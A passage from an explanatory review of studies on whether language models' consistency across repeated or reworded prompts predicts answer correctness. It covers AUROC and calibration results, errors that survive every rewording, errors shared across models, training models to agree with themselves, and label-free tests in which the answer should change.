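Consistency clearly helps predict correctness on most of these benchmarks, while the models' self-reported confidence is almost no help. C3 has the highest AUROC on all six, but its lead over repeated sampling is only 0.015 to 0.079. Its advantage in calibration is larger. On SimpleQA, its calibration error is 17 points, compared with about 40 for repeated sampling and paraphrasing and 78 for self-reported confidence.

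On every benchmark, paraphrasing predicted correctness slightly less well than repeating the same prompt. Wu and colleagues attribute this to changes of meaning in the paraphrases. The differences are at most 0.034, and the paper reports no error margins for the averages, so paraphrasing may not actually be worse, but the results don't suggest that it is better.

A score with a good AUROC can also rank many wrong answers near the top. Suppose a user accepts answers from the highest score down. The *average precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct, recorded at each correct answer and then averaged. For a random ranking, it is close to the overall share of correct answers. On SimpleQA, self-reported confidence ranks almost at random and has an average precision of 0.151, so roughly 15% of the answers were correct. C3 raises average precision to 0.389, which is a large improvement,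 but most of the accepted answers would still typically be wrong.

C3's average AUROC on MMLU statistics was weak, but the models fell into two groups. AUROC was below 0.6 for 11 of the 16 models, including 0.493 for GPT-4.1-nano, and between 0.68 and 0.79 for the other five, with the highest value for Llama 3.1 405B. Wu and colleagues observe that C3 generally becomes more informative as models in a family get larger, and suggest that some statistical concepts trigger the same misconception in many models.

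Part of the weakness may come from the test itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite has AUROCs close to 0.5 for every score, so its average precision should be close to its accuracy. Its average precision is about 0.17 for C3 and repeated sampling, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, but 0.58 for self-reported confidence. Asking the model for its confidence is unlikely to triple its accuracy on statistics questions, so the answers were probably elicited or scored differently in the two conditions.

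Rabinovich, Ackerman and colleagues (2023) had already used consistency to predict accuracy in *Predicting Question-Answering Performance of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*. They wrote paraphrases of factual questions by hand, which avoids the risk of errors from automatic paraphrasing. To estimate how likely a model is to answer a question correctly, they combined consistency with other measurements that earlier work had linked to accuracy. On five models of the time, this combination predicted correctness significantly better than their baselines. Making a prediction doesn't require a reference answer, but evaluating the predictions does.

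### When high agreement stops helping

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, studies the GPT-4.1 family more closely. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants each put a set of questions to two of the models, or to one model with two prompting styles, and drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1, for a total of 265,000 answers. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each participant wrote their own prompts, but the 50 answers behind each agreement score all came from the same prompt, so the study measures agreement across repeated samples, not across rewordings.

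Ding measures the *Spearman's rank correlation* between the agreement score, which is the plurality share, and whether the plurality answer is correct. This correlation is 1 if two quantities put the items in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation was positive in all 12 combinations of model, prompting style and benchmark, and ranged from 0.20 to 0.59.

These values look lower than the AUROCs above partly because the scales differ. If a share *p* of the answers is correct and no two scores tie, the two measures are linked by

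ρ = √(3*p*(1 − *p*)) × (2 × AUROC − 1)

When half the answers are correct, a perfect ranking gives a correlation of only 0.87. The lowest correlation, for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62, and the highest, for GPT-4.1-mini on AIME, to about 0.87. These AUROC estimates are slightly too high because real scores often tie.

The figures for GPQA show what a user would gain by accepting only answers with at least 80% agreement:

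| Model | Wrong overall | Results with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, step-by-step reasoning | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

For GPT-4.1, the rule lowers the error rate by only four points, because more than three-quarters of the results pass it. The model repeats its answers so often that consistency hardly distinguishes one answer from another. For GPT-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning, the same rule cuts the error rate by a third. Ding notes that training after the initial text-prediction stage can concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be correct, but he doesn't claim to have identified the cause.

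The model versions used in the course runs weren't recorded, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 GPQA questions with recorded versions. GPT-4.1's answers were again more consistent than GPT-4.1-mini's (0.89 against 0.82), although both models were 48% accurate. The overconfidence therefore seems real. Consistency also correlated less with correctness for GPT-4.1, but in so small a sample the difference could easily be due to chance.

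The questions also seem to affect which model's agreement better predicts correctness. On GPQA, agreement predicts correctness better for GPT-4.1-mini than for GPT-4.1. On the statistics questions that Wu and colleagues used, repeated sampling had an AUROC of 0.739 for GPT-4.1 and 0.536 for GPT-4.1-mini. Testing a model's agreement score on one benchmark therefore doesn't show that the score will work equally well on another.

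Some of the agreement on GPQA came from the models' preferences for certain option letters rather than from the content of the options. Ding put the options of 48 questions in two new random orders and drew 50 answers for each order. GPT-4.1-mini's most frequent answer had the same content across the orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose D too rarely, regardless of which option it labeled. An evaluator who repeats a multiple-choice prompt without reordering the options will therefore overestimate how consistently the model chooses the same content.

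Rewriting the prompt didn't remove the errors either. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who ran them. "Confidently wrong" means that at least 80% of the samples agreed and at most 30% were correct. Ding acknowledges that a few of these questions may have a wrong answer key.

*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) examines how much agreement on wrong answers exceeds what independent draws would produce. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 70% of the time, most of its samples will agree on that answer even when they are drawn independently. The paper describes the agreement on wrong answers as "essentially mechanical" for the open-weight models it tests.

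A small, exploratory test on newer models gave similar results. On 48 GPQA questions, each answered ten times, Claude Opus 4.7 had a mean agreement of 0.94 but an accuracy of 58%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an accuracy of 63%. Among answers with at least 80% agreement, 36% of Opus's and 20% of Sonnet's were wrong. Ding couldn't control the temperature in this test, and the five-point difference in accuracy is only two or three questions.

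Consistency is a weak signal of correctness, but it can still be useful when little depends on each decision. Ding used the recorded answers to simulate stopping sampling once a consensus had formed. This reduced the average number of samples per question from 50 to 19.8 without changing the error rate of the plurality answer. But using low agreement to decide which questions to pass to GPT-4.1 worked badly. The best version got 36% of the questions right, compared with 40% for GPT-4.1-mini alone.

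### Which benchmarks a model does well on

For benchmarks, the largest body of results is still the one that Cho and Watson collected for gpt-3.5-turbo, a model that is now several generations old. Here are five of their validation sets, with all figures multiplied by 100:

| Benchmark | Original accuracy | Certainty | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, multiple choice | 91.6 | 91.7 | 86.7 |
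| BoolQ, yes/no | 71.5 | 51.5 | 43.3 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 60.4 | 88.1 | 72.6 |
| MathQA, multiple choice | 49.8 | 64.4 | 29.8 |
| SQuADv2, free text without the passage | 25.4 | 90.4 | 64.6 |

The certainty metric makes the model look far more dependable on SQuADv2 than on BoolQ, even though the model answers only a quarter of the questions correctly on SQuADv2 and almost three quarters on BoolQ.

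The number of options accounts for part of this, because the same split of answers gives a higher certainty when a question has more options. BoolQ has the fewest options possible, and the SQuADv2 figure depends on whatever number of options Cho and Watson used for free text.

We can remove this effect by converting Gibbs' M2 back into pairwise agreement, which is not adjusted for the number of options. BoolQ has an M2 of 54.7, which with two options means that about 73% of all pairs of answers match. SQuADv2 has an M2 of 86.3. We don't know its number of options, but the factor *k*/(*k* − 1) lies between 1 and 2, so between 84% and 92% of the pairs match. The gap of 39 points in certainty shrinks to between 11 and 19 points in pairwise agreement, but SQuADv2 still scores higher. On the training sets, the range for SQuADv2 is 72–86% against 73% for BoolQ, so the number of options might explain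 the whole difference there.

The validation figures also indicate that unanimous answers were right more often on BoolQ than on SQuADv2, even though BoolQ had the lower consistency score. On SQuADv2, 84% of answer pairs matched. If six answers aren't unanimous, at most 10 of their 15 pairs match, so at least half of the questions must have received six identical answers. The model answered only 10.2% of the questions correctly in every wording, so at most a fifth of its unanimous answers were right. On BoolQ, worst-case accuracy was 33.5% and best-case accuracy was 93.2%. If every answer was a yes or a no, the model was unanimously right on 33.5% of the questions and unanimously wrong on 6.8%, so about 83% of its unanimous answers were right.

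Two things could produce so much agreement on wrong SQuADv2 answers. The questions were written about passages that the model didn't see, so it may have made the same plausible guess each time. The program that grouped the free-text answers may also have merged wrong answers that were merely similar. The published totals are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Consistency predicts correctness better among multiple-choice benchmarks. Across the nine multiple-choice validation sets in the same table, accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.68 with kappa and 0.52 with certainty. The correlation with kappa rises to 0.90 without TruthfulQA, which has the second-lowest accuracy of the nine but the third-highest kappa. TruthfulQA's questions invite misconceptions, and we would expect a model to repeat its mistakes on such questions.

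### Which models are more accurate

*Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (2023), an early comparison of models on TruthfulQA, found that models with more parameters tended to be more consistent. But for the smaller models, consistency stayed the same or fell slightly when calculated only on accurate answers, so their correct answers were no more consistent than the rest.

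*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* is a much larger study, covering 34 models and six multiple-choice benchmarks. It measures consistency by the unanimity rate over six wordings of each question, the original and five paraphrases. The correlation between accuracy and consistency was 0.79 for models with more than 15 billion parameters and −0.51 for smaller models, so the more consistent small models tended to be less accurate.

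The study suggests that weak models repeat one answer because they barely understand the question, but adds that this doesn't explain why the most consistent models are also the most often wrong. Its accuracy table points to a likely explanation. Six of the small models, from five different families, have almost exactly the same accuracy as each other on each of the six benchmarks (22% on one, 25% on another and 27% on a third, for example). This is unlikely to be a coincidence. The six models probably chose the same option number for every question, in which case their accuracy is the share of questions for which that number is correct. A model that does this is perfectly consistent but performs at chance. These six supply about a quarter of the data points for small models and may well be why the correlation is negative.

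A single model that nearly always fails can reverse the correlation between performance and robustness. Besides their own experiments, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use results from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables. On its FinQA dataset, which covers financial reports, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.04 for performance and 0.63 for robustness, the lowest performance and the highest robustness of 14 models. ToRR's robustness metric is supervised and measures how little a model's score varies between versions of a question, so a model that nearly always scores zero looks very robust. Over the 14 models, the correlation between performance and robustness works out at −0.11. Without Llama 3.1 8B, it is 0.61. On WikiTableQuestions, an easier dataset in the same benchmark, it is 0.98.

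In their experiments, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues measure robustness as the share of questions that receive identical output in all 24 configurations, which doesn't require an answer key. They report that performance explains 92.4% of the variance in robustness, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.96.

This correlation mainly shows that models give stable answers on easy benchmarks, and it is weaker evidence about the models themselves than it seems. Each data point is one model on one dataset, and performance varies much more across the six datasets than across the nine models. Average performance ranges from 45% on GPQA to 97% on IMDB, while all nine models are within two points of each other on IMDB. About 87% of the variance in performance, calculated from the published table, lies between datasets. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues draw much the same conclusion, arguing that robustness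 comes from mastering a task and not from a general trait of the model.

Models with nearly equal accuracy on a dataset can differ widely in consistency, despite the general trend linking the two. On BoolQ, the accuracies of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open models from OpenAI, were within a point of each other, but the larger model gave the same answer in all configurations on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on only 56%.

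Part of the relationship is also arithmetic, because very high accuracy forces high consistency. If 99% of a model's answers are correct and each question has 24 configurations, at most 24% of the questions can have an error, so the unanimity rate is at least 76%. There is no such minimum for a model with low accuracy. The measured agreement on the easy datasets is also well above what independent errors would produce.

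Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately, because it will improve as performance does. This is plausible as a forecast for whole benchmarks but less convincing as advice for deployment, since the models they tested changed their answer at least once on 6–19% of the IMDB reviews, even though that task is almost solved. They also didn't test any closed models.

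Improving accuracy doesn't necessarily improve consistency. In a side experiment, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* had models reason step by step five times and then took a majority vote. For most of the models that could do this reliably, accuracy rose by less than three points, while consistency across paraphrases fell by about 7%. Developers therefore can't rely on a correlation between accuracy and consistency across models to predict how a change that raises one will affect the other.

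### From a correlation to a single answer

Suppose that two models each answer 100 questions in six wordings, with these results:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a unanimous answer | 80 | 50 |
| Correct among these | 64 (80%) | 25 (50%) |
| Questions with a split | 20 | 50 |
| Plurality answer correct among these | 16 (80%) | 25 (50%) |

Model X is more consistent and more accurate. If we added models with the same pattern at 60%, 70% and 90%, the correlation between consistency and accuracy across models would be 1. Yet a unanimous answer from any of these models is no more likely to be right than one with a split vote. The correlation would help someone choose a model, but not decide which of its answers to believe. Statisticians call the mistake of assuming that a pattern across groups also holds for individual cases the *ecological fallacy*.

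Real models usually do better than this, as the AUROCs show, but how much better depends on the questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports how often a model's answer to a medical question was wrong when all eight samples agreed, which is a perfect consistency score. On three benchmarks, these answers were wrong 13.4%, 17.7% and 22.3% of the time. On the harder MedXpertQA, 29% of the questions still received eight matching answers, and 79.0% of those answers were wrong. To estimate how likely a unanimous answer is to be right, an evaluator therefore needs labelled questions that resemble the ones the model will face.

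Consistency also can't rank unanimous answers, because they all have the same score. *Unanimously Wrong* tries to separate them by asking the question again with retrieved evidence against the agreed answer. On the three easier benchmarks, 14.0–26.5% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 3.3–5.5% of the correct ones, but about three-quarters or more of the wrong answers stayed the same.

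## Wrong answers that survive every rewording

A model can be consistent or inconsistent on a question, and its plurality answer can be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. The five-question example contains all of them:

| | Plurality answer right | Plurality answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Q1 | Q4 |
| Inconsistent | Q2, Q3 | Q5 |

An evaluator without the answer key can see which row a question is in, but not which column. Rejecting every inconsistent answer removes the errors on Q5, but it also removes the mostly correct answers to Q2 and Q3 and keeps the consistent error on Q4. The filter's value therefore depends on how many of a model's errors resemble Q4 and how many resemble Q5.

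### Errors on financial questions

Zhang and colleagues counted all four combinations for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 200 questions from each of four financial datasets. Three datasets have multiple-choice questions from Levels 1 and 2 of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) programme and the Chartered Market Technician (CMT) exam. The fourth, FinQA, requires the model to calculate numbers from financial tables.

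For each kind of change that suited a question, another model wrote three variants, so each consistency score compares four answers. An observation is one question with one kind of change in one of six set-ups, which combine the two tested models with different models for writing and checking the variants. There were 23,170 observations:

| Consistency score | Correct | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
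| 0.8 or above | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Answers that scored below 0.8 for consistency were wrong almost six times as often as the others, so consistency is informative here. But so few answers scored below 0.8 that 60% of the errors still scored at least 0.8. If consistency had nothing to do with correctness, that share would have been about 90%, because about 90% of all answers scored at least 0.8.

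Of every 1,000 answers, a filter at 0.8 rejects 103, of which 35 are wrong and 68 are right. It accepts 897, of which 52 are wrong. The error rate falls by a third, and the evaluator loses about two correct answers for each wrong one. The filter's AUROC is 0.66. Zhang and colleagues agree that filtering helps but object to treating the accepted answers as certified. They advise first measuring the remaining errors on a small labelled sample.

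The four datasets had similar error rates but very different shares of consistent errors. These figures come from the published counts:

| Dataset | Error rate | Share of errors at 0.8 or above |
|---|---|---|
| CFA Level 1 | 7.9% | 48% |
| CFA Level 2 | 8.9% | 58% |
| CMT | 9.1% | 60% |
| FinQA | 9.0% | 83% |

Zhang and colleagues link the high rate of consistent errors on FinQA to its free-form answers. That may be right, but FinQA also needs a different method of comparing answers, and its answer key doesn't come from a professional exam. These differences could also explain the high rate.

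The 23,170 observations also come from only about 800 questions, or roughly 29 per question, so one mistake that persists across rewordings can count dozens of times. The 60% is therefore less certain than a total of 2,014 errors suggests.

### What the threshold does

Zhang and colleagues argue that their result doesn't depend on setting the threshold at 0.8. Consistent errors make up 7.2% of all observations at a threshold of 0.5 and 5.05% at a threshold of 1, and the share changes little above 0.6. They conclude that few of these errors are borderline cases.

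Most of this flatness comes from the score itself. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the certainty metric, normalised by the number of answers instead of options. With four answers, it can take only five values:

| How the four answers split | Score |
|---|---|
| All the same | 1 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.59 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.50 |
| 2, 1 and 1 | 0.25 |
| All different | 0 |

No multiple-choice score lies between 0.59 and 1, so every threshold in that range accepts only the answers on which all four match. For these questions, the curve would be flat there for any model. The small drop from 5.24% at 0.8 to 5.05% at 1 probably comes from FinQA, for which the paper gives no formula.

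Zhang and colleagues also report that only 942 of the 1,213 consistent errors (77.7%) had identical answers on every variant. This is hard to reconcile with the about 1,170 that had a perfect score, which should require identical answers.

Most likely, all the consistent errors on multiple-choice questions had identical answers, and the program that looked for identical answers never found a match on FinQA, perhaps because "12.5%" and "0.125" are different strings. The three multiple-choice datasets have 248, 317 and 377 consistent errors, which add up to exactly 942, and FinQA has the other 271. The results for each kind of change also fit this explanation. The share of identical answers is 100% for reordering or relabelling the options, which is possible only for multiple-choice questions, and 0% for added irrelevant text. If so, 77.7% is just the multiple-choice share of the consistent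 errors. That would also undermine the paper's finding that answers are most rigid under surface changes, since those changes apply only to multiple-choice questions.

In about 58% of the errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to the original question and all three variants. But three variants are a weak test of stability. If a model has an 80% chance of giving a certain wrong answer to each wording, independently, it will give that answer to all four wordings 41% of the time. With ten variants, or eleven wordings in total, this would fall to 9%. Some of the errors that survived three variants would probably not survive ten.

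### Larger models and better detectors

Larger models don't seem to make fewer consistent errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) study self-consistent errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They define these errors by repeating a prompt instead of rewording it. A model answers a question once at temperature 0 and 15 more times at temperature 0.5. If the first answer is wrong and the other 15 all have the same meaning, the error is self-consistent.

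They tested nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a growing share of the mistakes. Models of different sizes didn't necessarily make these errors on the same questions, because a larger model may correct some of a smaller model's errors and repeat one wrong answer where the smaller model's answers varied. None of the nine models is recent, but the financial study fits the pattern, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 made few errors and most of those were consistent.

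Tan and colleagues also tested how well several detectors separate right answers from each kind of error. The table gives the range of AUROCs over four models and two datasets:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probability the model gives to its answer being true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
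| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal activity | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The collapse of semantic entropy follows almost entirely from the definition. Tan and colleagues selected errors on which all the answers agreed, so these errors have the best possible consistency score, and a correct answer can at most tie with them. If the detector used the same samples, its AUROC couldn't exceed 0.5. (It drew fresh ones, which explains the few values slightly above that.)

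The other rows are more informative because those detectors don't count matching answers, yet they also do worse on self-consistent errors. The model assigns these errors high probabilities and often rates them as correct when prompted. The two classifiers do best, but they are trained on answers labelled right or wrong, so an evaluator without labels can't use them.

Wu and colleagues look for benchmark questions that produce consistent errors. For each question, they average accuracy and C3 over 16 models, then sort the questions into four groups. They call a question "mastered" if both averages are high, "brittle" if only accuracy is high, "biased" if only C3 is high, and "unlearned" if both are low. MMLU's statistics questions include a large cluster of biased ones.

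The boundaries between the regions are medians over all questions, so half the questions count as low in accuracy however well the models do. If the median accuracy were 80%, a question the models answered correctly 75% of the time could be labelled biased. Using medians also makes the biased and brittle regions the same size overall, apart from ties. The regions can therefore show which benchmarks have relatively more biased questions, but not how common consistent errors are. Even a biased question with very low accuracy may not have one repeated wrong answer, since random guessing also gives a high C3.

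### Asking a second model

Comparing a model's answer with a different model's answer might still reveal an error that survives every rewording. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Their best detector uses a second model for this reason.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two models on 4,264 items, apparently each a question paired with one kind of change. Both models made a consistent error on 159 of them, far more than the 45 the researchers expected if the models erred independently.

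The two numbers may not be comparable. Two models with error rates of about 10% would share about 45 errors in 4,264 items by chance, so the expected figure of 45 seems to cover errors of any kind. Consistent errors, at about 5% for each model, would coincide on only about 12 items. The models shared 282 errors in total, so the overlap is probably about six times the expected number for all errors, and more than that for consistent ones.

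As with the ten experts in the materials study, differences in difficulty could explain part of this excess. A second model is still useful despite the overlap. If each model was wrong on about 10% of the items, it made roughly 440 errors, 282 of which were shared. The other model answered the remaining 155 or so correctly, so comparing the answers would reveal a disagreement. Cross-model ensembling would therefore expose at least a third of each model's errors, although Zhang and colleagues write that it "does not detect" these failures.

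A shared error stays hidden only if both models give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens among 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if each had picked a wrong option at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

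Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on more errors. Pairs of more accurate models did too, even after the analysis adjusted for company. The most accurate model available to check a strong model's answer is therefore also the most likely to repeat its mistake.

The even-picking baseline slightly overstates the evidence for shared beliefs, because two models that both prefer option C will match more often for that reason alone. Ding corrects for such preferences by shuffling each model's wrong answers between questions. Among the GPQA questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14, or 71%, compared with 38% after shuffling. For Claude Opus 4.7, it was 6 of 12, or 50%, compared with 27%, a difference that could be due to chance. The samples are tiny, but the results are in the same direction as those from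 the leaderboards.

A larger vote has the same limits. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, each in a single wording. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 90.5% accurate. A majority vote of all 15 reached only 84.3%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, because models that fail a question choose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. (This average is too high if it includes questions that only one model failed, since one model always agrees with itself.) But voting was almost ten points more accurate than the average model, which scored 74.6%. It was less accurate than the best model partly because the weakest models had equal votes. The effect of shared errors is clearer when the vote is compared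 with the roughly 98% accuracy that a majority vote would have reached if 15 models with the same average accuracy had erred independently.

The low overlap that Tan and colleagues report doesn't necessarily conflict with these results. Their questions had free-text answers, so there were many more ways to be wrong, and they counted a match only if the second model repeated the same error in every sample. Their second model was also five times as large as the first and probably knew many of the answers. A second model seems most useful when it is strong and the answers are open-ended, but agreement between two models on a multiple-choice question is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

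### Why the answer stays the same

A model that has learned that the capital of Australia is Sydney can keep giving that answer however often the question is clearly reworded. Wu and colleagues suggest that biased questions trigger strong wrong priors (answers a model favours almost regardless of the details) or misconceptions that many models picked up in training. Tan and colleagues mention misconceptions in the training data and biases from later fine-tuning as possible causes, but they tested neither.

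The financial study rules out some simpler causes. When Zhang and colleagues reordered the options, the models still chose the same wrong content in 136 observations, so a preference for a certain letter can't explain those errors. Consistent errors were also about as common when the variants were translations (4.0–4.3% of observations) as when only the option labels changed (3.9–4.4%). The questions in the two groups may differ, but many of the errors evidently don't depend on a particular English phrase.

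Some errors persist because the prompt lacks information that rewording can't supply. Manrique and colleagues examined the ten legal questions that at least 14 of their 15 models got wrong. Two required a government resolution that wasn't in the prompt, and one concerned a court ruling that was probably too recent to be in the models' training data. On two others, the correct option was "both" or "none", but the models tended to choose a concrete answer instead.

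Other questions among the ten were themselves doubtful. One was ambiguous, one concerned a contested legal doctrine, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Ding also describes a GPQA question on which GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models answered D, while the answer key listed B. The four models may share a misconception, or the key may be wrong.

Even a few wrong answer keys can inflate the count of consistent errors. If 2% of the keys in the financial study were wrong, and the models did as well on those questions as on the rest, the wrong keys would account for about a third of the 1,213 consistent errors. The exam questions were professionally validated, but Zhang and colleagues report no audit of their own. An evaluator with limited time to check keys should start with the questions where strong models' answers consistently disagree with the key.

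### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers can also train a model to be more consistent, and *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) does this without an answer key. The model answers each question under 4 to 15 prompt templates. If more than half of the answers match, the method treats the majority answer as correct. Training then raises the probability of that answer under every template and pulls the model's less confident predictions towards its more confident ones. If there is no majority, the method skips the question.

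In the five-question example, perfectly successful training would make all six answers correct on both Q2 and Q3, skip Q5, and reinforce answer B on Q4. The unanimity rate would rise from 0.40 to 0.80 and average accuracy from 0.50 to 0.63. Plurality accuracy would stay at 0.60, because the method reinforces the majority answers without correcting any of them.

The example is favourable because the majority answer is right on both questions that change. If a model answered B to four wordings and A to two, and A was correct, the same training would turn two right answers into wrong ones. It would also create a new consistent error on a question where disagreement between the answers had previously been a sign of possible error.

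Hejabi and colleagues used the method to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on 11 language-understanding datasets. On average, pairwise agreement rose by 11.6 points, and F1, an accuracy measure that takes into account how well the model recognises each label, rose by 8.9 points, from 47.5 to 56.5. The training labels were the original model's majority answers, which had an F1 of 59.5, though with a different weighting of the datasets. The trained model therefore seems to have come close to the quality of those labels without exceeding it. The researchers also used labelled validation data to choose which version of the model to keep, so the process still needed some labelled data.

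The gains depended heavily on whether the majority was right. These are some of the results for Qwen, with one for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

| Model and dataset | Agreement before | Agreement after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 50.9 | 77.0 | 35.4 | 70.3 |
| Qwen, StoryCloze (story endings) | 85.2 | 97.3 | 85.4 | 96.3 |
| Qwen, ANLI R3 (logical inference) | 52.8 | 68.7 | 31.0 | 35.8 |
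| Qwen, CB (logical inference) | 46.7 | 50.3 | 31.7 | 31.8 |
| Qwen, WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 74.3 | 75.2 | 42.4 | 41.7 |
| Qwen, WiC (word meanings) | 85.0 | 87.0 | 11.5 | 10.0 |
| Llama, WiC | 59.5 | 65.1 | 35.4 | 29.8 |

On HellaSwag and StoryCloze, the model became more consistent and more accurate. On ANLI R3, agreement rose by 16 points but F1 by only five. On WiC, agreement rose and F1 fell for both models. Hejabi and colleagues note that Qwen's majority answers were least reliable on CB, WSC and WiC, the three datasets where its F1 fell or barely rose.

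An older method, swarm distillation, trains a model to give more similar answers across all templates, without first taking a vote. On WSC, it instead lowered Qwen's agreement from 74.3 to 68.6, while F1 rose from 42.4 to 46.1. Choosing between the two trained models by agreement alone would have meant keeping the one with the lower F1.

Training for agreement can also change how well a consistency score separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that has learned to repeat its majority answers disagrees with itself less often, whether those answers are right or wrong. An AUROC measured before the training therefore no longer applies, and an evaluator who wants to keep using disagreement as a warning needs to measure it again on labelled answers from the trained model.

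## Tests without labels in which the answer should change

A model trained only to agree with itself could get a perfect score, with a unanimity rate of 1 and a flip rate of 0, by answering "yes" to every yes/no question or "I don't know" to every question. Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorPrompt*, call a system that always refuses "trivially consistent", so they report accuracy next to every consistency score. An evaluator without an answer key can instead change the question so that the correct answer must change in a known way.

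*AnchorPrompt* shows why tests in which the answer should change are useful. It tests three models on multiple-choice questions about audio recordings. When 40% or 60% of a recording was silent, Audio Flamingo 3 kept its original answer on 79–88% of questions, depending on the benchmark, and the other two models did so on 63–80%. Audio Flamingo 3 had the highest rate on every benchmark. When the whole recording was silent, the right response was to decline, but Audio Flamingo 3 still chose an option on every question, while the other two did so on 17–73%.

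Partial silence lowered Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy by 3–8 points, so the model does use the recordings. But some of its consistency may come from never refusing to answer, because the metric counts a switch from answering to refusing as a change. A model that always refuses would pass the silence test, so Mousavi and colleagues also count refusals on clean recordings. Neither test requires an answer key, and no fixed response can pass both.

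### Negation, order and a changed subject

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the general rule. If some questions *x* stand in a relation *P*, their correct answers *y* must stand in a relation *Q*:

*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) ⇒ *Q*(*y*₁, *y*₂, …)

Paraphrasing is the special case in which the questions mean the same thing and the answers must match. When a model's answers violate the relation *Q*, at least one of them is wrong, just as when its answers to paraphrases disagree.

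*Negation.* Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that a bill will become law this year and, asked separately, a 55% probability that it won't. The two probabilities should sum to 100% but sum to 115%, so at least one is wrong. A model that answers "yes" to every question also fails, because its two answers contradict each other. The negation has to be exact. One pair of questions in the study asks whether over half of the US Senate will be women in 2035, and whether half or less will be. If the second question used "less than half" instead, "no" would be the right answer to both in a Senate split 50–50.

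*Order.* An event that happens by the end of 2028 has also happened by the end of 2030, so its probability for 2030 must be at least as high as for 2028. Forecasts of 30% for 2028 and 20% for 2030 break this rule. A model that forecasts 30% for both dates follows it, even though that leaves no chance that the event first happens in 2029 or 2030. A model that always gives the same number therefore passes an ordering check, which catches only answers in the wrong order.

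One test changes the subject of a question and checks whether the answer changes too. If a model names the same city as the capital of Australia and of New Zealand, at least one answer is wrong. The test is weak because any two different cities pass, but it catches a model that ignores which country the question names. The evaluator has to know that the correct answers differ. The test wouldn't work for the official languages of Brazil and Portugal, because both are Portuguese.

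### Changing the hazard or the place

Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) apply the last idea to long answers in a framework called *SCORE*, unrelated to NVIDIA's framework of the same name. They generated 1,412 questions that an engineer or planner might ask about natural hazards in the United States, such as how wildfires threaten the power grid in San Diego. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 answered each question using five research abstracts that a search program retrieved for it. There are no reference answers. The evaluators paraphrase each question, which should leave the answer much the same, and separately change the hazard, the place or both, which should alter it.

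After paraphrasing, the average similarity to the original answer was 0.89 for GPT-4o and 0.86–0.87 for Gemini, depending on the evaluating model. When the hazard or place changed, similarity fell noticeably for both, as it should, but Gemini's answers changed less. The paraphrase test alone would not have shown this difference clearly, because the two models scored almost the same on it. Shomee and colleagues suggest that Gemini's answers were more generic, so much of the advice still applied after the change. On a separate measure, GPT-4o's answers also contained more specific details that the evaluators could verify in the abstracts, which supports this explanation.

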